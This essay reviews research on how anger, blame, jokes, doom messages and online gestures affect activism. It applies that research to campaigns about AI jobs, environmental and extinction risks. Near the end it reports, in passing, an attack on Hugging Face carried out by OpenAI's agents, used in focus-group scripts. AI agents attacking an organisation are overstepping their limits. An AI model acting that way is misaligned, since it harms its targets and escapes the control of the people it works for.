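Outrage seems to have been linked to signatures in two small ways that nearly cancelled out. Petitions shared with more outrage tended to get more reposts, and petitions with more reposts tended to get more signatures, which amounted to an indirect advantage of about 3 per cent. But among petitions with similar numbers of reposts, those shared with more outrage got about 2 per cent fewer signatures. Spring and colleagues can cite the wider audience in support of their view, and Brady and Crockett can cite the failure to turn that audience into signatures.

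Leach and colleagues acknowledge that correlations can't establish cause. Furious language may be more common for causes that few people can do anything about, for example, although the results held when the researchers controlled for the petitions' content. They also scored what people wrote rather than what readers felt, so the results don't contradict the link between felt anger and action. For someone writing about AI, the safest lesson is that an angry post should also mention what "we" can do, since language about agency and identity went with more signatures. Agency and identity resemble two of the three factors in the social identity model.

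Moral conviction may also lead people to act. Flinders University's *Climate change outrage fires up protests* (2026) describes research with more than 580 Australian adults, who responded to a controversial mine in Queensland and, separately, to an animal welfare case. Although the headline refers to outrage, the findings are about moral conviction. People who saw nature or animals as worth protecting for their own sake, not just for their usefulness, had stronger convictions. According to Lucy Bird, who led the study, conviction drives both everyday activism and more radical action, especially when people believe that others share their values. This supports the 2023 extinction statement's aim of making experts' concern common knowledge, though people who are committed to an action may still not take it.

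### When blame helps and when it backfires

The evidence about blame is less direct than the evidence about anger. Van Zomeren and colleagues describe group-based anger as a readiness to confront those responsible, so naming a culprit should give angry people someone to confront. The Prisoner's Dilemma paper also cites experiments in which researchers made people angry and found them more willing to punish, but these experiments did not manipulate blame. To isolate the effect of blame, researchers would have to compare a message that names a culprit with an otherwise identical one that doesn't, and record who acts.

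The social identity model suggests when blame should help. Suppose a studio replaces four illustrators with an image generator. A post that blames the studio describes an injury that other illustrators share, and names an employer that can rehire people or negotiate with a union. It could therefore strengthen all three factors. A post that blames "tech bros" may make readers just as angry and give them the same sense of "us", but it gives them less reason to believe they can win.

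Blame can also deepen divisions between groups, partly because readers misjudge how angry other people are. Brady, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, asked Twitter users how outraged they felt about what they had posted and compared their answers with observers' guesses. Observers consistently thought the writers were more outraged than they had reported. The error was larger among observers who spent more time learning about politics on social media. In follow-up experiments, people who overestimated individuals' outrage went on to overestimate the outrage, hostility and extremism of whole groups.

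An irritated post about "AI people" could therefore convince some programmers that artists in general despise them. This mistaken belief would harm a campaign against job losses that needs both groups. However, the experiments measured beliefs about groups, not whether anyone then refused to join a coalition.

Contempt may affect which actions people choose. *Emotional responses to state repression* (2026) surveyed 1,375 subscribers to the mailing list of Extinction Rebellion UK, a climate group known for disruptive protest. Subscribers who expected the authorities to crack down on protest tended to feel angrier, and anger was linked to stronger intentions to take both conventional and rule-breaking action. Contempt was linked only to stronger intentions to break rules, and fear to weaker ones. The respondents were committed activists, and because this was a survey, planning to break rules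 may have led to contempt rather than the reverse. Still, organisers who want lawful protest have some reason to prefer posts that make people angry at a decision over posts that make them despise whoever made it.

Punishing one person can also make a wider problem look solved. After an American hunter killed Cecil the lion in Zimbabwe in 2015, viral petitions called for hunting reforms and for the hunter's punishment. Punishing him would have met one of these demands without changing the rules for anyone else. Similarly, a company could fire an executive over a chatbot that harmed children but leave the chatbot unchanged, while its competitors kept selling theirs. Nobody has shown that the firing would satisfy people who are angry about AI. Researchers could test this by telling some petition signers that the culprit had lost their job, then asking all the signers to support a change in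 the law.

Attention to one case can lead to action that goes beyond blaming one person. The petition demanding justice for George Floyd, whom a Minneapolis police officer murdered in 2020, became the most widely shared on Change.org. Leach and colleagues note that more organised and strategic responses followed the initial condemnation. Campaigners who blame a particular AI executive could name the rule they want in the same post, so that they still have something to ask for if the executive resigns.

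## Experiments on whether jokes, doom messages and small online gestures replace action

Jokes may replace action by making a danger seem trivial, doom messages by making it seem hopeless, and small gestures such as likes or badges by making people feel they have already done their part. Researchers have tested all three ideas, but mostly on climate change, health and politics rather than AI.

### Enjoying a joke without taking it seriously

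In 2007 the communication researchers Robin Nabi, Emily Moyer-Gusé and Sahara Byrne proposed that humour has two opposing effects on persuasion. People who find a message funny pay closer attention to it and argue with it less, which should make it more persuasive. But they may decide that the speaker was only joking and ignore the message when they form an opinion, which the researchers called message discounting. For example, someone who laughs at "Robot uprising postponed. It got stuck on a captcha" may remember the joke but not count it as information about whether AI is dangerous.

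The discounting may not last. Nabi and colleagues also considered a "sleeper effect", in which people later remember the point of a message but forget why they dismissed it. If that happens with jokes about AI, an experiment that measures opinions straight after a joke will underestimate the joke's influence.

Discounting also depends on whether people recognise the joke. In 2009 Heather LaMarre, Kristen Landreville and Michael Beam studied how Americans understood Stephen Colbert, a comedian who was then playing a pompous conservative commentator on television. Liberals and conservatives found him about equally funny, but conservatives were more likely to think that he was only pretending to joke and meant what his character said. Similarly, if someone posts "I for one welcome our AI overlords" to mock the technology's promoters, a few of those promoters could take it as sincere support.

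Memes can also help people cope. In an online experiment with 748 people during the Covid-19 pandemic, Jessica Gall Myrick, Nabi and Nicholas Eng found that those who saw memes felt more positive emotions than those who did not. These emotions went with greater confidence about coping with the pandemic. This confidence is different from efficacy. A translator who feels able to cope with losing work to AI might have more energy to organise, or might see less need to prevent the loss. The experiment didn't test either possibility because it measured feelings rather than action.

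The best-known counterexample to the idea that laughter replaces action is a long television segment from June 2014 by the comedian John Oliver on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally. Oliver mocked the cable companies, then urged viewers to send comments to the Federal Communications Commission, the American regulator that was considering new rules. The commission's comment system soon struggled with the volume, which shows that people can laugh at a subject and still act on it. The commission adopted strong rules the following year, though Oliver can't take all the credit, since President Obama and many campaigners and technology companies also wanted them.

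Unlike Senator Gallego's "clanker" post, Oliver's segment gave people a next step. Researchers could easily test how much this matters by showing two groups the same joke about AI, one with a link to a public consultation and one without, and counting the comments each group submits.

### Why fear might lead to avoidance

There are two main theories of why frightening messages could fail. According to the first, terror management theory, awareness of death causes deep anxiety, and people protect themselves by holding on to their self-esteem and their culture's values. Reminding them of death should therefore make them defend what they already believe. Trippenbach and colleagues rely on this theory when they argue that extinction messages fail because people avoid thoughts of death.

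Terror management theory is famous, but the evidence for it is disputed. Many Labs 4, a large replication project, repeated a classic experiment in which people wrote about their own death and then judged essays for and against their country. It found little sign that writing about death strengthened people's preference for the essay supporting their country, even in laboratories that had followed advice from the original researchers, although defenders of the theory disputed the analysis. The theory also doesn't predict that everyone will turn away from reminders of extinction. If such reminders make people defend their existing values more strongly, those who already campaign against AI might become more committed.

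The second theory concerns fear appeals, which are messages that describe a danger to change people's behaviour. In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed that people who hear such a message first consider whether the danger is serious and could affect them. If they think so, they consider whether they can do anything effective about it. Those who think they can will try to control the danger, while those who think they can't will try to control their fear by avoiding the subject, denying the threat or making fun of the person who raised it.

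A call-centre worker who reads a post saying that AI will take her job within two years may scroll on to something more cheerful. She has a way to respond to the danger itself if the post adds that her union will negotiate over AI next month and needs members to fill in a survey. On Witte's account, some people who ridicule "doomers" could be frightened themselves and see nothing they can do.

Fear appeals still seem to motivate people when they don't include advice on what to do, though less strongly. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled 248 samples with more than 27,000 people. Fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations on average. They worked better when they included advice on what to do, and better for one-off actions than for repeated ones. The researchers identified no circumstances in which fear appeals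 backfired. Many of the studies were about health, however, where people can often act alone, for example by getting vaccinated. Someone who is afraid of AI usually needs to believe that other people will act too.

The type of fear may also matter. *Fear motivates and dread stalls*, a British study, measured ten emotions that people were feeling, whatever the cause. People who felt more fear were more supportive of climate policy, while those who felt dread were not. None of the ten emotions predicted whether people took climate action. The study measured emotions instead of provoking them, so it can't show that fear caused the support.

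### The 63-country climate experiment

Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, ran the closest existing test of whether a doom message increases talk without increasing action. They analysed responses from 59,440 people in 63 countries, each randomly assigned to one of 12 groups. Eleven groups each received a different message or exercise designed by behavioural scientists, and the control group read a passage from Dickens's *Great Expectations*.

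One of the 11 was written in what the researchers call a "doom and gloom" style. It drew on real news reports to tell readers that climate change was happening faster than scientists had thought. It also said that anyone worried mainly about polar bears and rising seas was "barely scratching the surface of what terrors are possible". Participants rated their emotions before and after reading the illustrated text.

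Everyone then answered questions about their belief in climate change, support for nine policies and willingness to share a post on social media. Finally, they could volunteer for a tedious task. Each page showed 60 numbers, and participants had to pick out those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. For each page they completed, up to eight, the researchers paid to have a tree planted. Participants could stop at any time.

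The table combines these results with those in *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide* (Berkebile-Weinberg, Goldwert and colleagues, 2024), which covers 51,224 of the participants, from 60 countries. The paper divides them into liberals and conservatives at the midpoint of each country's sample.

| Outcome | Effect of the doom text | Largest average increase from any of the 11 |
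|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change (0 to 100) | No significant change among liberals or conservatives | 2.3 points, from describing local disasters |
| Support for climate policies (0 to 100) | No significant change among liberals, a fall among conservatives | 2.6 points, from writing to a child who will read the letter as an adult |
| Willingness to share a post | 12.1% more than in the control group | 12.1%, from the doom text |
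| Trees planted (0 to 8) | A fall among both liberals and conservatives | None |

The doom text therefore increased sharing, the easiest action on offer, more than any other message did, but reduced the action that took the most effort. The estimate for sharing is fairly precise, with a 94 per cent chance that the true effect lies between 9.8 and 14.6 per cent. Vlasceanu and colleagues also found that the text appeared to reduce policy support among people who started with low or moderate belief in climate change.

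This result matches what critics of doom messages fear, but it is weaker evidence for displacement than it first appears, partly because the doom text took a long time to read. Doell, Todorova and colleagues (2024) report in *The International Climate Psychology Collaboration* that the typical participant spent 213 seconds on it, while the control group had to spend only ten seconds on a passage from Dickens. The four messages that reduced planting across the whole sample typically took between 163 and 346 seconds. People who had set aside 15 minutes for a survey may have run out of patience.

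When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for reading time, five messages increased tree planting. Most of the five were short, and the doom text was not among them. The adjustment is imperfect because people chose how long to read, and careful readers may also be more willing to do the number-sorting task that measured tree planting. Outside a survey, though, reading time still matters because it leaves less time for action, as venting does.

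Another possible reason is that the text made planting a tree seem pointless. Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest this explanation, and it fits Witte's theory, since readers learned about enormous dangers and were then offered one small remedy. If so, a larger remedy might have produced a different result. Tree planting is also a private act. Someone who sees no point in it might still join a protest, which the experiment did not measure.

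The researchers also considered whether sharing replaced planting, as it would if people felt they had already done their part. In all 12 groups, people who were willing to share the post also tended to plant more trees, which is some evidence against this. But people who care about the climate will probably do more of both, and the experiment couldn't isolate the effect of sharing on planting because everyone had the same opportunity to share. A better test would offer the sharing button to a random half of participants and compare how many trees the two halves planted.

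The task was also better at detecting decreases than increases in pages completed. In the control group, 53.1 per cent of people completed all eight pages, the maximum, so even a very inspiring message could not have led them to produce more trees.

In *Emotional reactions to climate change predict climate-friendly outcomes in 63 countries*, Spampatti and Doell (2025) looked only at the 5,167 people who read the doom text. These readers' anger, anxiety, depression, fear and guilt all rose, and those with stronger negative emotions scored higher on belief, support, sharing and tree planting. Indifference predicted inaction better than helplessness did. This result and the overall fall in tree planting can both be true. The long text may have made every reader less patient, while the readers it upset most still planted more than the indifferent ones, perhaps because they already cared more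 about the climate.

The doom text made people more willing to share a practical tip that eating no meat or dairy for two out of three meals a day could cut food-related carbon emissions by 60 per cent. Passing on such advice is more useful than repeating that everyone is doomed. However, the result covers only willingness to share, and it excludes the third of participants who did not use social media.

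Willingness to share was also a poor guide to concern across countries. Average belief in climate change was 85.7 per cent and varied little between countries, but the proportion of people willing to post ranged from 17.6 per cent in Latvia to 93.3 per cent in Kenya. People in a country where few post about AI may likewise be worried about it.

Another message, unlike the doom text, told readers that people could still make a difference if they came together to demand change. It gave examples of success, such as the recovery of the ozone layer and protests that had pushed governors in the American Midwest to build charging networks for electric cars. Berkebile-Weinberg and colleagues found that this message increased belief and policy support among both liberals and conservatives. But it didn't increase tree planting among liberals, and it reduced tree planting among conservatives. A sense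 that action could work seems to have helped people support collective remedies without making them more willing to do a dull task alone.

In a linked study, academics and members of the public predicted how the messages would affect Americans in the sample. The academics predicted the effects on belief and policy support better than the public did, but neither group accurately predicted the effects on tree planting. This gives some reason to doubt confident claims that doom messages will rouse or paralyse people.

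The results may not fully apply to AI. Nearly everyone in the experiment already believed in climate change, whereas only a minority of voters in The Argument's poll expected AI to cause human extinction. A doom message about AI would therefore reach many more doubters, and it was doubters whose policy support fell in the climate experiment. But the public has heard climate warnings for decades, and messages about a less familiar danger might change more minds.

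### Fear with something to do

The climate group Extinction Rebellion (XR) has long combined alarming language with an invitation to join. In *Tell don't ask*, Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters (2026) worked with XR's British branch to test this approach on more than 350,000 Facebook users in and around Birmingham, Cardiff and Oxford. The adverts invited people to register interest in a local XR talk.

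The researchers randomly varied the adverts' wording and pictures. Some adverts politely asked people to take part, while others told them to, using XR's usual phrase "don't stand by idly". The picture showed a flood, a protest, or a diverse group of people who didn't look like stereotypical XR activists. Commands drew more clicks than requests, and a command with a picture of flooding was the most effective combination. LSE's *Tell, don't ask* (2026), an interview with Shreedhar, adds that polite requests did worse in all three cities and with all three types of picture.

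Shreedhar's explanation is that people expect the tone of a message to fit the situation. If an advert shows a flooded street but only gently invites readers to a talk, they may doubt that the advertiser believes the warning. A post that predicts the end of humanity and then asks readers to subscribe to a newsletter could have the same problem. But the trial compared only adverts and did not collect people's reasons for clicking, so the explanation remains a plausible guess.

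Engagement also varied by city. It was highest in Birmingham and lowest in Cardiff, even though Cardiff faces a higher risk of flooding. Shreedhar suggests that a real danger won't move people unless they know about it and connect it to the cause. Campaigners who use a picture of a data centre to warn about runaway AI could face a similar difficulty, since viewers may connect the building with noise, water and electricity bills instead.

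The trial offers some hope that a frightening message can lead people towards collective action when it also invites them to an event. The evidence is limited because every advert included the invitation, so the researchers could compare ways of inviting people but not measure what the invitation added to the fear. They also counted clicks rather than attendance, and Shreedhar acknowledges that there is a big gap between the two. A click is closer in effort to sharing a post than to sorting eight pages of numbers, so the XR adverts may have prompted the same kind of easy action as the doom text did. An organiser could measure attendance by asking people at the door which advert had brought them.

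### When a small gesture is enough

Critics call easy online support "slacktivism", a blend of "slacker" and "activism". Moussaoui and colleagues (2022), in *Slacktivism or Commitment*, describe it as low-effort, low-risk support that has almost no effect on the cause itself. It includes wearing a badge as well as liking a post, so the practice is older than social media. Critics claim that such gestures achieve nothing, which may be true but harmless, and that they make people less likely to do something useful afterwards. The second claim describes the substitution form of displacement.

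A small gesture could, for psychological reasons, lead people to take either more action or less. People like to be consistent, so someone who has signed a petition about chatbots may start to see themselves as a person who acts on the issue. But people also want to look good, and they may feel less need to do more if a public gesture has already impressed their friends.

*The Nature of Slacktivism* (Kristofferson, White and Peloza, 2014) proposed that whether a small gesture leads to further help depends on who can see it. In a series of experiments, people were invited to show free, token support for a cause, either publicly or privately, for example by accepting a poppy, signing a petition or joining a Facebook group. They were then asked for a larger contribution, such as a donation or volunteer work. People who had shown their support privately gave more help than those who had shown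 it publicly. The private supporters had gained no admiration from others, so they more likely helped later to stay consistent with their own values.

This is better evidence than a survey, because the researchers controlled what kind of gesture people made. But public gestures reduce action only if public supporters help less than similar people who were never offered a gesture, so the gap between private and public supporters is not enough by itself to show a reduction. If 30 per cent of private supporters volunteer, compared with 20 per cent of public supporters and 20 per cent of people with no badge or petition, the public gesture has not reduced volunteering, although a private one would have increased it.

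Most gestures about AI on social media are public by design, such as an artist adding #stopAIart to a profile. Someone who fills in a union's confidential survey gets no public recognition for it. Campaigners might therefore get more from supporters by following a public post with a private request. Kristofferson and colleagues also found that public supporters became more helpful when they thought about how the cause matched their own values. A message such as "you posted because you care about illustrators' work, and the hearing is on Thursday" would draw on that connection.

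Some small gestures don't lead to further action even when they are private. Environmental agencies and charities have promoted calculators that show people their individual carbon footprints, a type of tool that the oil company BP first developed and promoted. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* tested this feedback alongside other strategies and found that it did not change behaviour, while some of the other strategies did better. Posts that tell people how much water their chatbot questions use resemble these calculators. They might also fail to change behaviour, and even if they succeeded, they would mostly lead individuals to use chatbots less, which would have little effect.

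The slacktivism charge is more popular than studies of real movements justify. In a 2020 review, Hedy Greijdanus and colleagues found mixed evidence that online activism hinders offline protest. In most of the research, people who were active online were also more active offline. Commitment to the cause must explain part of this, but the review also describes ways online activity can cause offline action. People who post about their experiences discover that others share them, form communities, agree on what members should do and tell one another where to go. In repressive countries, the authorities can also use this visibility to identify activists.

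Kristofferson and colleagues studied how a gesture affects the person who makes it, but much of a post's value may come from its effect on what other people do. In the earlier hypothetical example of a planned data centre, posting reduced residents' own attendance at the council hearing by five. If their posts had persuaded six neighbours to come, more people would have attended than if nobody had posted.

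## Experiments on messages about AI risk

The danger that a post about AI describes may affect how many people it brings to a local hearing. Since 2024 several teams have studied this by showing people different messages about AI and comparing their reactions. Most of the experiments test either whether warnings about extinction make people care less about near-term harms or which harms make people most willing to act. Only a few measured what people did afterwards.

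### The distraction argument

Critics who make the distraction argument say extinction warnings draw attention away from near-term harms such as biased software and deepfakes. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna made this argument in Scientific American in 2023. They also objected that too much of the research available to policymakers comes from corporate laboratories or from academics with disproportionate industry funding.

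Others have applied the argument to students and lawmakers. *Big Bang, Low Bar* cites a Washington Post article about elite universities in which critics complained of an obsession with "one kind of catastrophe to the exclusion of many others". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from cyber attacks, child abuse material, terrorist content and disinformation. The Lords committee did accept that catastrophic risks could not be ruled out.

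These critics are worried about different people's attention. A newspaper reader, a doctoral student and a minister have different amounts of time and different reasons for spending it on AI, so the argument could be true of one of them but not the others.

### What extinction headlines did to readers

The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi tested the argument on ordinary readers in three online experiments in 2024, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). The experiments involved 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, and nobody took part twice.

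The researchers randomly divided participants into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions on one topic: existential risk, near-term harms such as bias and misinformation, or the benefits of AI. The control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of The New York Times so that the texts would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

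Participants then rated statements about AI's existential risks, near-term harms and benefits. In February they rated whether AI was likely to cause each outcome or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question mixed several ideas, so in May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. In June they asked all three questions.

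The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. If the distraction argument is right, ratings of near-term harms should have fallen at the same time. The table shows how those ratings differed between people who read extinction headlines and the control group.

| Rating of near-term harms | First experiment to ask | Repeat in June |
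|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 in February | +0.12, uncertain |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 in May, uncertain | +0.07, no clear effect |
| Impact if they happened (1 to 10) | −0.42 in May, borderline | +0.11, no clear effect |

"Uncertain" here means that the result was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of tests. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and even if the headlines had no effect, three or four would look significant by chance, on average.

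Only the fall of 0.42 points supports the distraction argument, and it narrowly missed significance after the adjustment. The larger June experiment did not reproduce it. A calculation from the published figures suggests that a true fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale would be hard to reconcile with the June result. However, half the participants in the May experiment were British and none in the June experiment were, so the June result can't rule out a fall among British readers.

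Concern may have held up partly because the ratings did not have to add up to a fixed total, so a participant who gave extinction a nine could also give job losses a nine. Participants also seem to have thought about existential risks and near-term harms separately, since their answers about the two formed distinct clusters. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* concludes that people can tell theoretical dangers from tangible ones and take both seriously. The February result even suggests that reading about one danger from AI makes people slightly more wary of others.

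In all four groups of the June experiment, participants thought AI was more capable of causing near-term harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. But they rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd if they took the existential statements literally. The scale stopped at ten, which may not have left enough room to show how much worse extinction would be than a biased hiring tool.

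Hoes had no obvious wish to defend extinction warnings. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes a post in which she called the existential scenarios "sci-fi doom", and argues that any bias she had would have made her less likely to report the finding. She may still have been pleased to find that people put present harms first.

### Lawmakers, funders and newsrooms

Hoes and Gilardi's participants did not have to divide a fixed amount of time or money, as many decision-makers do. Suppose a parliamentary committee has time for ten hearings on technology and plans to spend four on deepfakes. If it replaces two of those four with hearings on runaway AI agents, it has crowded out a near-term harm, even if every member is just as worried about deepfakes as before. An editor with one front page and a foundation with one annual budget face similar choices. The experiments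 did not include such decision-makers, and reading five headlines once is very different from being lobbied for years.

*Attention on existential risk from AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that interest in extinction has probably not drawn attention or resources away from current harms. Among political parties, there may have been little attention to draw away. In late 2024, researchers surveyed 11,418 people in Germany, Italy and the United States to learn whether voters wanted policies that promote automation, restrain it or compensate people for its effects. They ran the survey because neither AI nor automation featured prominently in party programmes or social media posts in Europe or the United States. Concern about extinction can't have pushed job losses out of programmes that barely mentioned AI, though the same may not hold for 2026.

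Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants to support and sign a petition for responsible AI development. Their article doesn't report the petition results, so it shows how headlines affected beliefs but not whether anyone became more willing to act on them.

### The Seismic message test

Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 to compare how compelling they found messages about different AI harms. The survey used 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling, with actions such as signing a petition or contacting a representative in mind. A typical participant saw each message three or four times.

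Researchers call this method maximum difference scaling. It stops people from giving every message top marks, much as asking voters to name the country's most important problem stops them from saying they are very concerned about everything. A message that people pick as best and worst equally often scores zero.

Jobs had the highest average score, followed by children. The three messages about children all did about equally well, which suggests that the theme mattered more than the wording. Weapons of mass destruction came in the middle, and inequality, mental health and existential risk did worst. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth. One unpopular message explains much of the poor result for mental health: "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore."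 Without it, the theme's average was zero. Because each theme had only three messages, one clumsy sentence can lower a theme's rank.

The scores measure which messages people prefer rather than how many people each message would persuade to act. Suppose a message about jobs would get 10 per cent of readers to sign a petition and a message about extinction would get 9 per cent. If nearly everyone finds the jobs message slightly more compelling, it will win nearly every comparison and appear far ahead. The order would look the same if neither message got anyone to sign. Participants also had to predict their own behaviour, and people who find a message compelling may still not act on it.

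Trippenbach and colleagues found that plain statements of risk to jobs and children worked better than appeals to consensus or emotional storytelling, perhaps because their messages were too short to tell a story. In *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, Ward and colleagues gave 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia a full short story about facial recognition bias, deepfakes, a harmful chatbot or the design of chemical weapons. Each story had one version about an individual victim and another that used statistics to show the problem's scale. All the stories increased concern about AI, and Ward and colleagues recommend using vivid ones, ideally with an identifiable victim. Extinction is hard to present this way because everyone would be a victim and no one would be left to help.

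### The Social Change Lab trial

In March 2026, Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, ran a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults to get a more direct measure of willingness to act. The lab says in Truthout's *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Spreading Globally* that it tested 11 arguments about AI's harms, including surveillance, biased algorithms, job losses and extinction. Environmental damage scored highest on its index of willingness to act, at 100. Jobs scored 58, harms to relationships 38 and extinction 14, the lowest score.

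The top argument scored exactly 100, so the lab appears to have scored the others relative to it. The scores are not percentages of people. The lowest score was 14, so zero probably stands for something other than the worst argument, such as no more willingness than in a comparison group that read no argument.

If so, the index shows the order of the arguments and the relative size of their effects, but not their absolute size. The extinction argument would score 14 if it made an extra 1.4 per cent of people willing to act and the environmental argument made an extra 10 per cent willing. It would also score 14 if the figures were about 0.3 per cent and 2 per cent, in which case a campaigner could reasonably ignore the difference.

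The sample size also limits how finely the arguments can be ranked. If the lab divided participants evenly, about 300 people read each one. If, say, a quarter of one group signed a petition, another group's rate would have to differ by about seven percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. The gap between the top and bottom of the index may well be real, but neighbouring arguments could easily swap places if the experiment were repeated.

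By the end of the trial, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. This is stronger evidence of willingness than an answer on a scale, but the figure combines all participants. Some would have signed without reading anything, since most people in Britain already favour regulation. Measuring an argument's effect on signing would require comparing its readers' signing rate with that of people who had read something unrelated.

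According to some accounts of the trial, anger was the only emotion that predicted action, but the lab wrote only that anger was the emotion "most strongly associated" with action, ahead of fear and anxiety. The lab's weaker claim is safer, and it fits what van Zomeren and colleagues found about anger and collective action. However, the trial doesn't establish that making readers angrier would produce more signatures, because the lab controlled which arguments people read, not how they felt. People who already disliked AI companies may have been both angrier after reading and more likely to sign.

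### Why the two rankings differ

Both tests placed extinction last but disagreed about what should come first.

| Harm | Seismic, United States, October 2025 | Social Change Lab, Britain, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Not included | 100 |
| Jobs | Highest average | 58 |
| Children | Second highest | Not a separate argument |
| Relationships | Not a separate theme | 38 |
| Extinction | Lowest average | 14 |

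The simplest explanation for why the environment did not come first in Seismic's test is that none of the messages covered it. We don't know how Americans would have ranked an environmental message in October 2025. By the following year, data centres had become a national dispute in the United States, and such a message might have done very well.

The two teams also asked people to do different things. Seismic's participants compared messages side by side, which favours worries that are already familiar. Social Change Lab notes that jobs are the AI harm people mention most often without prompting, even though the argument about jobs was much less effective in its trial. Workers who expect to retrain at their own expense can be very worried about job losses without seeing how a petition would help. Someone who objects to a data centre's use of water, by contrast, can oppose a planning application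 and imitate decades of environmental campaigns.

Other experiments suggest that both themes can influence opinions about policy. In Brodeur's 2025 experiment with 2,142 people, negative messages about AI's environmental impact increased support for regulation and reduced support for government subsidies. It made little difference whether the messenger was a scientist or a journalist. Social Europe's *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (2026) describes a spring 2024 survey in 11 countries that presented different scenarios for AI's effect on employment. Demand for strict rules on workplace AI was highest when job losses brought firms no extra profit, and fell sharply when AI also created new jobs. The scenario affected voters across the political spectrum, and those on the radical right were as sensitive to it as anyone else. The effect of a message about jobs may therefore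 depend on what it says about who gains.

The finding that messages about extinction ranked last is harder to dismiss, because two teams found it in two countries with different methods. But neither team compared extinction warnings with and without a believable remedy. Trippenbach and colleagues explain the result partly through terror management theory, but acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that it applies to AI. It is equally possible that people thought extinction was unlikely or saw nothing they could do about it.

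### Who ran the tests

Both organisations want more people to campaign on AI, and both have published arguments that their results support. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend using concerns about jobs and children to build public pressure for rules that would also reduce catastrophic risks, such as independent audits and safety testing before release, and their test favours this strategy. But they also take extinction seriously and write that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so they had to accept that what had persuaded them did not persuade most other people.

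Social Change Lab has ties to environmental campaigning. On the funding site Manifund, it lists the Climate Emergency Fund among its recent backers and says its founder worked extensively with Extinction Rebellion. In the Truthout article, it says the results should "concentrate the minds" of climate organisers and their funders. A finding that messages about the environment work best is convenient for the lab. But it raised money for the project by promising evidence to AI safety campaigners, and in Waging Nonviolence (2025) it offered lessons for a future AI safety movement. Many people in that audience would have preferred messages about extinction to do better.

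The lab registered its plans before the trial, which made it harder to choose a flattering analysis afterwards. It had originally pitched smaller experiments in both Britain and the United States, each with eight conditions. Changing a design before collecting data isn't suspicious, but the lab's results cover only one of the two countries it had hoped to study. An American team with no stake in any of the harms could resolve much of the uncertainty by repeating the trial with the environment, jobs, children and extinction all included.

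### Warnings that did change minds

Both rankings also come from surveys that Seismic and Social Change Lab did before the summer of 2026. At the time, campaigners who warned of runaway AI had to describe a hypothetical event. Since July, they have been able to cite the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) suggests that the support given for a warning about AI affects how people respond to it. The research firm held focus groups in late July and August with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial to show how they feel about each passage as they hear it. The July script supported its warning of catastrophe by citing Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August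 the firm replaced the three executives with a simple account of the Hugging Face attack. Most participants had not heard of it, many were horrified, and catastrophic risks no longer struck them as far-fetched.

The August script covered jobs, data centres and harm to children first, then the attack, and finally future catastrophe and regulation. The near-term harms gave the audience a reason to keep listening, so campaigners may be able to discuss both these harms and existential risk. The script also included an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, and participants responded by naming films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator*.

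Engagious's comparison of the two scripts is evidence about what persuades, but it was not an experiment, because Engagious did not assign people to the scripts at random and changed other passages at the same time. For example, it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the more popular claim that AI is dehumanising. Its summary gives neither the number of participants nor a sponsor. Engagious also reports that participants in July supported all six proposed policies, including testing by the Department of Energy and an emergency "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. People may therefore support these policies without a vivid warning, though one could still affect how hard they are willing to push for them. Some conservative men feared that American rules would leave China unconstrained, and most of those men supported a binding international agreement.

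Extinction warnings can also change the views of people who have chosen to listen. In March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Trippenbach and colleagues had cited the book's title as the kind of message most people would dismiss. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of the audience taken before and after the event, which included a 13-minute talk by Soares, a longer conversation in which Kestin raised counterarguments, and audience questions. Kestin and Soares could match the before and after answers of 89 of the roughly 180 people who attended.

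Participants estimated the chance that AI will cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power if companies continue largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from 50 to 70 per cent. This overstates the change, because people chose from seven broad ranges and the median moved from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. The average rose by only about six points, and 54 of the 89 people did not change their answer. The largest shift was among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine of whom raised their estimates and none of whom lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

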